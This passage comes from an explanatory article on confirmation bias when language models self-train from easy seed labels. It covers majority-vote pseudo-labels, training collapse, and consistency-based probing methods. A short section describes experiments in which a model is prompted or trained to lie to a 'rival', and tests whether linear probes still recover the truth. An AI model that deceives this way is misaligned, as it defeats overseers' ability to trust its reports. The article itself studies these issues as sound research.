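# Confirmation Bias When a Model Labels Hard Examples Starting from Trusted Easy Ones

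## Training a model on its own labels, starting from easy examples

Self-training is a machine-learning method used when only some of the examples come with correct answers. A developer trains a model on those examples, has it answer the rest, and then trains it again, counting the model's answers as correct. An answer attached to an example is called a *label*, whether it is a category, a number or a whole solution. A label that the model assigns and then trains on is called a *pseudo-label*.

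The idea of training a model on its own labels dates from the 1960s. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analyzed a signal detector that learned by "using its own output instead of a teacher". Unlike a machine with a teacher, it did not converge to the best possible detector, but Scudder calculated that it would do almost as well in practice. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied the idea to deep neural networks that read handwritten digits. With 600 labeled images, adding the network's own labels (pseudo-labels) for the unlabeled ones cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, credit Lee with the first use of the method in deep learning for vision.

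Lee split the digits at random, so the labeled ones were no easier than the others. Self-training is more difficult when only the easy examples have labels and the model has to label progressively harder ones itself.

### Why trusted labels stop at the easy items

Almost anyone can check school arithmetic, but few people can check a step in a research-level argument, and even specialists are unreliable on some questions. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) cite specialized physics problems that have objective answers but that people with or studying for a PhD get wrong as often as 40% of the time.

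Correct labels are scarce partly because of their cost. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) deals with assistants that operate other software. User requests pile up in logs for almost nothing, but an expert has to write and check each correct response field by field. Money could in principle fix that shortage. It helps less with the tasks that worry Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about the hidden aims of another. Hiring more reviewers for such tasks does not help much if they all make the same mistake.

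A developer may start with a small set of trusted labels, all on easy items, called *seed labels*. A *hard item* has no trusted label because people cannot reliably judge it. The *ground truth* for an item is its correct label, known independently of the model in training. In experiments, researchers usually have the ground truth for the hard items, but they withhold it during training and use it afterwards to score the result. A developer facing a truly hard item cannot score the result this way.

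### The loop, on a pool of five items

Self-training from easy seeds goes roughly as follows.

1. Train the model on the seed labels.
2. Have the model answer every item in the unlabeled pool.
3. Keep the answers that pass some selection rule, such as a minimum level of confidence or of agreement between repeated attempts.
4. Retrain on the seed labels together with the kept pseudo-labels.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model.

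EasyRL, from *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is a current example of this approach. The selection rule matters because it determines the order in which items enter the training set. If the model is more consistent on items only slightly harder than the seed examples, those enter first and may prepare it for harder ones.

An invented example shows the bookkeeping. The seeds are 4 + 3 = 7, 9 − 5 + 2 = 6 and 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The pool holds five arithmetic problems, ordered from easiest to hardest. Any current language model could solve them easily, but here they stand in for problems that nobody can grade. The reader can see the right answers, while the imaginary developer cannot.

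Language models generate text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The developer samples five answers per item and takes the most common one, a *majority vote*. The selection rule keeps that answer if at least four of the five agree.

| Item | Ground truth (hidden) | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × 4 − 5 | 7 | 7 (5 of 5), keep | 7 (5 of 5), keep |
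| B: 17 × 6 | 102 | 92 (4 of 5), keep | 92 (5 of 5), keep |
| C: 2 + 3 × 4 | 14 | 14 (3 of 5), drop | 14 (4 of 5), keep |
| D: 18 × 6 − 4 | 104 | 94 (2 of 5), drop | 94 (4 of 5), keep |
| E: 20 − 2 × (7 − 3) | 12 | 12 (2 of 5), drop | 12 (3 of 5), drop |

In round 1, only A and B pass. B's label is wrong because the model made an error carrying a digit, but the model made the error consistently, and the rule measures only consistency. The model then trains on the three seeds plus A and B. After this extra practice, C, which the model had been getting right by a narrow margin, passes in round 2. D passes too, with the same carrying error that the model has just practiced on B. E is left for a third round.

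The majority answer is right on three of five items both before and after the second round. The round still looks like progress to the developer, because the training set has grown and agreement across the pool has risen from 16 of 25 samples to 21 of 25.

### Three forms in language models

The most direct version is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model's weights on new examples. *Getting the Parameters Right* first trains a "seed model" on the labeled requests. The seed model proposes several responses to each unlabeled request, and a filter trained only on labeled data selects the ones that are probably correct. The paper then fine-tunes the original base model, not the seed model, on the enlarged set.

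Some versions use no seeds. The large-scale variant of internal coherence maximization, a method from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), starts with the pretrained model's own guesses for the entire dataset. It splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, relabels the part left out, fixes any contradictions among the new labels, and repeats. The only outside inputs are the questions and the rules about which labels contradict each other.

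A developer can also run the loop without changing the weights. In *few-shot prompting*, the prompt contains a handful of worked examples before the new question, and the model infers the task from them. Hase and colleagues count this as a way of fitting a model to data, and used eight or ten examples per prompt. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the name bootstrapped few-shot for the self-labeling version, in which the worked examples use the model's own earlier predictions. Each pass relabels the training set, using labels from the previous pass in the worked examples. A developer who somehow learned that a pseudo-label was wrong could delete it from the prompt, whereas removing a wrong lesson from the weights takes more training.

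The remaining form is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. The rule normally compares each answer with the ground truth. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used no true labels in training. For each question, they sampled 64 responses, took the most common answer as the pseudo-label, and gave a reward of 1 to responses that matched it and 0 to the rest, training on 32 of the 64. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on a set of competition problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a graduate-level science test.

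Seed labels can be used in the same training batch as the votes. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trusted answers for labeled questions and uses a constructed signal, such as the vote, only for unlabeled ones.

Zuo and colleagues, like many others, turned rewards into updates with a *group-relative* method, usually known by its abbreviation GRPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the update as a comparison of several answers to one question. An answer earns credit for beating the average of its group, and its raw reward does not matter beyond that. In symbols, answer *i* with reward *r_i* has the advantage

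*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question and six of them agree. The six have reward 1, the other two have reward 0, and the mean is 0.75. The advantage is about +0.58 for each majority answer and about −1.73 for each of the other two. This is desirable if the majority is right. But if one of the other two is correct, training pushes against it three times as hard as it pushes in favor of each wrong majority answer. When all eight agree, every advantage is zero, so the question has no effect on the model through this term, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

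### Two different hopes

People who propose training a model on easy examples to make it good at hard ones may be relying on either of two things, which the literature does not always distinguish.

One is *easy-to-hard generalization*: train on easy items, stop, and find that the skill carries over. No hard item enters the training set and the model never labels anything for itself. Hase and colleagues measured this with what they call the supervision gap recovered,

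(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised),

where each term is accuracy on hard test items after training on easy data, on hard data or on nothing. If an untrained model scores 50%, one trained on hard items 70% and one trained on easy items 66%, easy training has recovered 80% of the gap. On four question-answering datasets they usually found between 70% and 100%. They suspect that the easy examples mostly draw out knowledge the model already had from pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, and that this works about equally well at any difficulty.

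Later work has somewhat weakened that encouraging result. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them. They divided each dataset into ten difficulty bands, fine-tuned models on one band and tested them on the others. The gains were mostly in neighboring bands. As the difficulty gap widened, the gains shrank, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning.

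The two papers measure somewhat different kinds of difficulty. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that most such measures correlate weakly, if at all, with a model's errors. Both kinds matter for self-training, because difficulty for humans determines which items have trusted labels and difficulty for the model determines how many of the pseudo-labels will be wrong.

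The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) likewise reports that models fine-tuned to generate solutions got worse when they moved from easy problems to hard ones, or from hard to easy. But *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small graph problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the hard cases, and GRPO did best. Training on easy problems seems to help partially with hard ones, and it helps least when the gap in difficulty is widest.

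The other hope is that the model can label the hard items itself and then train on its own answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that several self-labeling methods have matched fine-tuning on ground-truth labels while using only unlabeled questions and a pretrained model. Zuo and colleagues found that their trained models could beat the starting model's majority vote, which one might have expected to be the upper limit.

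The loop depends on easy training carrying over to hard examples and on the model improving by training on its own labels. In the first round the model has seen only the easy seed examples, so its pseudo-labels are only as good as its easy-to-hard generalization. In later rounds it also trains on those pseudo-labels. If easy training does not carry over, the model is weak on hard items, whereas if self-labeling goes wrong, the model has been trained on wrong answers and may now give them more consistently than before.

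### Two ways for the labels to go wrong

Item B in the invented pool shows the smaller failure, a single mistake that becomes permanent. The model's wrong answer passed the selection rule, and training on it raised its share of the votes from four out of five to five out of five. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency of a self-trained model to become surer of its own wrong pseudo-labels because it trains on them. Wang, Wang and colleagues report in *Beyond Majority Voting* that voting often induces it.

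Taking more samples addresses only one of the two sources of error that *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes. With few samples, the vote may miss the answer the model gives most often, and more sampling corrects that. But the model's most frequent answer may itself be incorrect (a *wrong consensus*), in which case more samples will only confirm it. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in a separate paper also titled *Beyond Majority Voting*, observe that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks.

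The larger failure occurs when the model applies a wrong rule consistently. In round 1, the two samples for item C that disagreed with the majority both came out as 20, the result of working strictly from left to right, adding 2 and 3 before multiplying by 4. This rule is wrong, but it gives the right answer on all three seeds and on item A. If the model had favored this rule a little more, it would have labeled C as 20 and E as 72, and each label would have supported the other. A filter for stray errors would have found none, because the labels would all have followed from one consistent procedure.

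The wrong rule a language model learns may rely on a feature of the text rather than follow a procedure. Canavan and colleagues worry about features that stand out to a model more than truth does, such as whether a character mentioned in the prompt agrees with the proposed solution. If that character is always right on the easy items, "agree with the character" fits every seed label, and a developer who tested the model on the seeds would see a perfect score.

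## How an early wrong label becomes permanent

In the invented pool of arithmetic problems, the model answered 92 to 17 × 6, trained on that answer, and then gave it more often. Image classification researchers found and named this effect years before anyone tried the method on large language models.

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, trained networks to recognize house numbers and everyday objects, in one case from only 250 labeled pictures plus many unlabeled ones. In the methods they set out to improve, a single network produces a target for each picture as teacher and learns to match that target as student. The training loss adds two penalties, one for misclassifying labeled pictures and one for departing from the targets, some of which are wrong. If the second penalty has too much weight, departing from an old target raises the loss more than misclassifying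 a labeled picture does, and the network stops learning anything new. Tarvainen and Valpola called this confirmation bias. According to *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), the network then keeps predicting the same targets.

Later work focused less on the balance of loss terms and more on the wrong labels themselves. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) uses "confirmation bias" to mean a network's overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. Here, the term covers a confident error only once self-training has made it worse. If a model is confidently wrong straight after pretraining, that is still an ordinary error.

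### What one update does

Suppose a network gives a picture of a wolf a 60% probability of being a husky and 40% of being a wolf, so the pseudo-label is "husky". The usual training loss is −log *p*(husky), which is small when the network gives "husky" a high probability. A training step raises the network's score for "husky" in proportion to 1 − *p*(husky) and lowers the score for "wolf" in proportion to *p*(wolf). The calculation doesn't use the correct label. With a step of size 1 on the scores, the probability of "husky" rises from 60% to 77%, and a second step raises it to 84%.

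The selection rule makes this worse. If it keeps labels above a confidence threshold, a wrong label that barely passed in one round passes easily in the next. The trusted labels can correct the error only indirectly, through the weights the model uses for every picture. *Certainty Driven Consistency Loss on Multi-Teacher Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes networks that get stuck in this way on incorrect targets, which later training can hardly revise.

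### When more votes make the label worse

A majority vote looks like a safeguard, since it averages over many attempts. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* works out when it is one, for the simple case of questions with two possible answers. Call *ρ* the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. Let *B* equal 1 if the model's most frequent answer is wrong (a wrong consensus) and 0 if it is right. Let *V* be the probability that a vote over *m* samples misses the most frequent answer, which can happen by chance. The probability that the vote produces a wrong label is then

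*U* = *B* + (1 − 2*B*)*V*.

If the consensus is right, this reduces to *U* = *V*, so the only danger is bad luck in sampling. If the consensus is wrong, it becomes *U* = 1 − *V*, and the label is correct only when the sampling happens to miss. The paper also bounds the role of luck:

*V* ≤ exp(−2*m*(*ρ* − ½)²).

*V* therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. Across a pool of questions, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of questions with a wrong consensus, which more sampling does not reduce.

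If a model gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a vote over 15 samples gives a wrong label about 79% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 98% of the time. Voting on this question is therefore worse than taking a single sample. On a question the model gets right 60% of the time, voting raises the chance of a correct label by the same amounts, which is why it helps on average when the model is mostly right.

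That is the situation before any training. For the effect of training on the vote, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive a simple rule. If *p* is the probability of the majority answer, then training against a fixed vote until no further gain is possible gives

*p*′ = *p*·e^(1/β) / (*p*·e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*),

where β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the model before the update. In other words, the odds of the majority answer increase by a constant factor. A single real update goes only part of the way.

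Suppose, for illustration, that each update multiplies the odds of whichever answer won the vote by 1.5. If the wrong answer keeps winning, the question develops like this:

| Wrong votes so far | Share of samples with the wrong answer | Chance that the next vote of 15 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 79% |
| 1 | 69% | 94% |
| 2 | 77% | 99% |
| 3 | 84% | 99.9% |

The question can still end up with the right label, but nearly all of that chance comes at the start. If the first vote happens to be right, the odds return to even and either answer can win from there. Across all possible paths, the wrong answer becomes permanent about 89% of the time with 15 samples per vote and about 99% of the time with 101. Taking more samples makes the labels more stable, but here it also makes a lucky correct vote much less likely. By the end the samples all agree, so the group-relative update for this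 question is zero.

Real questions usually have more than two possible answers, and then a wrong answer can win with well under half of the samples.

### A run that ended in full agreement and no correct answers

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* includes a run that comes close to the worst case. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, was trained on AIME25, the 30 problems from a difficult 2025 American mathematics competition. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels was near zero from the beginning and stayed there during training, while the average share of samples that gave the most common answer climbed steadily toward one. The model's accuracy on the problems eventually fell to zero.

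The untrained model scored only 0.8% on these problems, so accuracy could not fall far. The rise in agreement is more informative, because a developer without the answer key would have seen the model become steadily more consistent, which often accompanies real improvement on easier problems.

The paper's proposed remedy, PC-Dr.DPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In PC-Dr.DPO, the preferred response matches the pseudo-label. The method measures how strongly the samples agree on each question. When agreement is weak, it concentrates the training on pairs where the model already favors the preferred response, which keeps the update small. When agreement is strong, it spreads the weight more evenly over the pairs.

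This is a sensible way to handle sampling variation, since a narrow vote could easily have gone the other way, but it doesn't address a wrong consensus. An answer that appears in 30 of 32 samples counts as reliable whether or not it is correct, and the paper acknowledges that a wrong consensus generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. A second component stores the responses to a question once they all agree, and trains on them again if the majority later changes. This helps keep the model from forgetting good answers, but it would preserve a unanimous wrong answer equally well.

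The results fit this reading. PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 model-test combinations. On AIME25, though, it did not beat plain voting with any of the five models. The two methods tied on one model, PC-Dr.DPO did worse on two, and both collapsed on the other two.

### Sharpening what the model already favors

He et al. argue that all of this happens because rewards that a model generates for itself *sharpen* the model, which means they make its initially favored answers more probable without adding outside information about which answers are correct. For majority voting, He et al. prove that if the majority answer to a question never changes and each update makes it more probable, its probability converges to 1. They extend the analysis to rewards based on the model's confidence, such as low entropy (little spread in its predictions for the next word).

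They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, for 100 passes each, rewarding it for low entropy. On 22 of the problems, training did not change whether the model's top answer was right. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

At a larger scale, the same model was trained on about 17,000 competition problems with voted labels. At first it did as well as a copy trained on the true answers, and sometimes better. Later, its accuracy on other tests fell while the voting reward kept rising. He et al. tuned settings such as the batch size and the number of samples for five kinds of self-generated reward. Nearly every setting eventually led to failure, and tuning mainly changed how soon it happened. With the most stable combination they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

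The theorem alone does not predict a collapse this deep. If every question kept its initial majority answer, the model would end up always wrong on the questions where that answer was wrong and always right on the others. Its accuracy would settle at that of the original vote, which is usually higher than that of a single sample. In the collapsed runs, almost no pseudo-labels were correct by the end, so the majority answer must have changed from right to wrong on many questions. The theorem treats each question separately, but in a real model, every update changes weights shared by all the questions.

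Whether training caused a collapse also depended on the size of the training set. In 600-step runs by He et al., training on 512 or more problems caused a collapse, but training on 32 or 128 did not. With 32 problems, the model moved about half as far from its starting point as it did with 512. They hypothesize that with a small set, the model memorizes a few isolated answers and its general behavior stays mostly intact.

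Average accuracy can stay stable even as a model gets worse on some problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through training with voted labels. Across three models and two sets of problems, accuracy dropped on 21.6% of problems, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before. The share of problems with lower accuracy depended heavily on the model. On one set of 500 problems, it was 53.8% for a small Llama model from Meta and 0.8% for a newer Qwen model.

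For the problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer initially won the vote about 58% of the time, but almost never did by the last third of training. Once the model got worse on a problem, it rarely recovered. This is probably the most direct evidence that wrong labels become permanent in practice, and it suggests that many were not inevitable at the start.

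### Why the first rounds matter most

To test how much the timing of errors matters, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, trained a small network to tell apart two interlocking crescents of points in a toy dataset. The network's pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labeled points per crescent, but much less accurate with 2. The network corrected few of its wrong pseudo-labels after the first 25 of 200 training iterations.

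Wen and colleagues then grouped the points by position, spread the few trusted labels within each group, and added the resulting labels to the network's own for five rounds. They tried this at the start and at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through. On average over 20 experiments, the earlier they added these labels, the more accurate the final network was.

The extra labels were more accurate than the network's own mainly at the beginning, which may explain part of that advantage. But the model also has more rounds in which to become confident in early errors, as in the table above. When labeling starts from easy items, the first pseudo-labels usually go to items slightly harder than the trusted ones, and a mistake there enters the training set before the model labels anything harder.

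### Random noise and empty agreement

Two other problems resemble confirmation bias and need separating from it.

Random label errors, such as an annotator mistyping one label in ten, don't depend on the model, so retraining it does not produce more of them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) shows that their effect can be mild. If each right-or-wrong reward flips independently with probability ε, below one half, the expected update keeps its direction and its size is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the model learns the same thing at 40% of the speed.

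Wrong labels that stay fixed during training can do surprisingly little harm, even when the errors are not random. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels replaced, most combinations of model and subject did nearly as well as with clean labels. Qwen models tolerated 70% on mathematics and science, while others did worse at 50%.

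When Rahman and colleagues switched to voted labels, only the models specialized in mathematics showed lasting improvement. The comparison with 30% noise is not quite fair, because 70% of those labels are still correct. But unlike a fixed set of errors, voted labels can get worse during training as the model does.

The other problem is that a model's answers can agree without depending on the question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a model could earn the full voting reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Real training runs have ended similarly. Rahman and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with voted labels. It improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged toward a single output. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*,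 found that a collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same answer each time. They note that giving an identical response to everything maximizes a reward for consistency, and this may be easier to learn than mathematics.

In confirmation bias proper, each wrong answer still depends on its question, as when a model answers 92 to 17 × 6. Empty agreement is much easier to notice because the same answer appears under unrelated questions. It also helps explain why accuracy can fall below the level that sharpening alone would give, since a stock answer spreads to questions that the model used to get right.

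### The case that wrong votes still help

Wilson and colleagues argue that a model often learns more from a pool full of wrong votes than the discussion so far suggests. That discussion implies that the model should learn very little, but it considers one question at a time. An update combines the contributions of many questions and changes weights that all of them share. In the paper's measurements on three smaller models, with 64 to 128 questions per batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions accounted for the rest.

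To test the idea, Wilson and colleagues recorded how each sampled response would change the model if training rewarded it. They then calculated two updates from the same responses, one using the majority votes and one using the true answers. In the first batch for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions that allowed the comparison. The majority-vote update as a whole still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these questions. After correcting for chance variation between batches, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, in all five models they examined.

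Their explanation depends on how errors add up. If wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their total grows only with the square root of the number of questions, while the part of the correct signal that the questions share grows with the number itself. In a large enough batch, the signal wins. In symbols, the size of the misdirected part relative to the correct update, *R*, satisfies

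*R*² = ε · (*s_e*² / *s_g*²) · [1 + (ε*N* − 1)*c_e*] / [1 + (*N* − 1)*c_g*].

Here *N* is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the fraction with a wrong majority. The terms *s_e* and *s_g* are the typical sizes of the error and of the correct contribution from one question, while *c_e* and *c_g* measure how far the errors, and the correct contributions, point the same way across questions. *R* shrinks toward zero as the batch grows if *c_e* is zero, whatever the error rate, but some misdirection remains at any batch size if *c_e* is positive.

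Wilson and colleagues found direct support for this when they corrupted about 20% of the correct rewards for a smaller Qwen model. When they chose the rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they used one rule for all questions, flipping the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, the cosine between the corrupted and correct updates fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. When that rule flipped about 31% of the rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

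Wilson and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with voted labels and tested it on 134 difficult problems outside the training data. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would correct. Lin and colleagues report a much lower figure, 0.7%, but they tracked the problems the model was training on, over many passes, whereas Wilson and colleagues tested different problems after a short run.

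On a set of 500 problems, training on voted labels raised majority-vote accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true labels raised it to 84.5%.

### Whether those conditions hold on hard items

Wilson and colleagues say their result holds only when the errors do not share a direction, the batches are large and varied, and the labels come from the current model. When they used votes from the frozen starting model instead, the labels were almost as accurate but delivered only 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for fresh votes. They also warn against going over the same questions until the errors accumulate. Across the nine steps they examined, errors were already building up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

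Fresh labels are easy to arrange. Batch size is more of a problem because the useful signal is weaker on harder questions. At the start of training, the correct contributions from questions with a wrong majority were less than a third as aligned with one another as those from questions with a right majority. By the formula above, the shared signal starts to dominate at roughly 1/*c_g* questions, or about 45 where the majority is right and about 150 where it is wrong. He and colleagues used batches of 32 when they varied the size of the training set, and this small batch size may partly explain the collapses they observed.

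The comparison also leaves out questions on which the sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, because the true answers then give no update to compare with. This removed 92 of the 256 questions in the first batch. Putting them back left the direction about the same but increased the relative size of the misdirected part from 0.43 to 0.75. On a hard item, the model may never produce the correct answer. A pool of such items would provide no correct signal for the votes to approximate, and any improvement would have to come from easier questions in the same batch.

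Even when training on wrong votes helps, it may help only with other questions. He et al. selected 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong, and trained the model on those alone. Accuracy improved on two separate sets of competition problems. On the 32 training problems, the votes matched the true answer once or twice early on and never after the first 100 steps. This result is encouraging for someone who wants a generally better model, but the training failed to produce correct labels for those 32 problems.

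The condition that errors be unrelated is the hardest to rely on. Wilson and colleagues measured it on mathematics problems with known answers, using models that had not first trained on a narrow set of easy examples. They expect voted labels to fail when many questions trigger the same misconception. Training on easy seeds could create such a misconception, for example the left-to-right rule that fits every seed in the invented pool. The errors this rule causes on harder items would be related, so adding more problems of the same kind would reinforce them.

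## Labels that agree with one another but follow the wrong rule

A wrong concept can fit every seed label, as the left-to-right rule did in the invented arithmetic pool. Suppose a developer wants a model to judge whether arguments are valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises, and the seed labels cover only short arguments that a trained person can easily check. The model could learn the rule "this argument is valid" or the rule "an expert would find this argument persuasive", and either could fit all the seed labels. But the two rules can disagree on harder arguments, since experts may accept a long, polished proof with a well-hidden gap or be unconvinced by a correct proof in clumsy notation.

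Comparing the labels of very similar proofs would expose some scattered mistakes, but not a consistent habit of labeling by persuasiveness.

### Why seeds and coherence may both fail to decide

The argument has three premises.

1. The intended rule and a rival rule give the same label to every easy item and different labels to some hard ones.
2. Seed labels cannot show which of the two rules a model has learned.
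3. Both rules give coherent labels on the hard items. *Coherence* is how well one can predict the labels in a set from one another, and how free the set is of contradictions.

If all three hold, the result depends on *salience*, how readily a model picks out a feature of its inputs without being told which feature matters. After stress tests with salient features, Canavan and colleagues suspect that such methods rely mainly on salience.

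The first premise is false for validity and persuasiveness in their ordinary senses. "All fish can fly, salmon are fish, so salmon can fly" is a valid argument that persuades nobody of its conclusion. A developer who thought of this could add such arguments to the seeds, and the labels would then distinguish the two rules. But they would not rule out a slightly different rule, "an expert would be persuaded that the conclusion follows". The seed labels come from experts, whom the developer trusts because they are reliable on easy items. This rule therefore fits every correct seed label, whichever easy items the developer chooses, and differs from validity only where experts are wrong. From here on, "persuasive" has this narrower meaning.

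The second premise is close to a truism, but Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, measured how much two rules can disagree on new items after agreeing on all the old ones. The experiments used *linear probes*, small classifiers that take as input a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability.

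In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the expected answer are always the same with an ally and opposite with a rival, so a probe fitted on ally trials could be measuring either one. Jayabahu compared two probes on a Llama model, one fitted under a reference prompt and the other under a variant of it. Neither made any errors on new ally trials with the variant prompt. On the rival trials, one probe correctly ordered a random pair of trials with different bits 98.6% of the time, and the other did so 8.0% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

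In a Gemma model trained to lie to rivals, probes fitted only on ally trials scored 0.6% on average. Probes fitted on labeled trials of both kinds, with about twice as many examples, scored 100%. The true bit was still recoverable, perhaps only because the prompt had stated it. But recovering it required labels from trials where the two rules differ, and no such labels are available for hard items.

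The third premise is the most open to dispute. Two arguments that reach opposite conclusions from the same consistent premises cannot both be valid, yet each might persuade an expert who reads it alone. If the pool contains many such pairs, the persuasiveness labels will contradict one another, and a coherence test can detect them, unless the imagined expert's judgments are also consistent.

### An early attempt to find truth by consistency

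*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which trains a linear probe without labels. The method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations on both. If the probe measures truth, its two probabilities should add up to one. The paper proposed that few other features in a language model are likely to behave this way.

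Call the two probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to one. The second penalizes low confidence, since a probe that always output 50% would satisfy the first term.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy both conditions. Let *h* be 1 for questions with the feature, such as having an even number of words, and 0 for the rest. If *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, the first term is [*h* − *h*]² = 0. The second term is also 0 because one of *h* and 1 − *h* is always 0, so no probe can have a lower loss. A second theorem shows that for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, another probe with the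 same loss sorts them that way.

These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They ended each prompt about a movie review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The simpler methods had mostly learned to tell which word came last, as had many of the contrast-consistent probes.

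A subtler experiment more closely resembles the problem of easy seeds. The prompts described Alice, who classifies texts by topic but always gives the wrong answer for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes followed Alice on companies and were accurate on the other topics. Their training differed from that of the rest only in the random starting weights. Both kinds of probe would have looked accurate to a developer who had trusted labels only for the other topics.

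Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more consistency conditions would solve this. A language model predicts text by many people, so it probably represents what many of them believe, and a person's beliefs can be consistent without being true. Their argument is a conjecture about future methods, but it applies directly to the imagined expert.

Later analysis suggests that the consistency condition contributed little even when the method worked. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes with each term of the loss alone, on five datasets where the full method did well. Average accuracy was between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term, and between 81% and 100% with only the term against hedging. The term against hedging pulls a probe toward the directions in which the activations vary most, so it favors salient features, which in these datasets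 often included truth or something close to it.

### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, was designed partly to avoid this weakness. It adds a stronger condition, *mutual predictability*, which is how well the model can infer each label from all the others. Each task is a true-or-false judgment, such as whether a solution to a math problem is correct. The model reads the other labeled items as examples in its prompt and gives a probability for the label of the remaining one. For a labeled set *D* with items *x_i* and labels *y_i*, the mutual predictability is

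*P*(*D*) = Σ log *p*(*y_i* | *x_i*, all the other labeled items).

This is high when the labels look to the model like instances of a single concept. It can also be high for an empty reason, since labels are easy to predict if they are all "true". The method therefore adds a penalty *I*(*D*), a count of contradictions under simple rules that the developer supplies. Two different answers to one question cannot both be correct, for instance, and response A cannot be better than response B if B is better than A. The full score is

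*U*(*D*) = *α* · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*),

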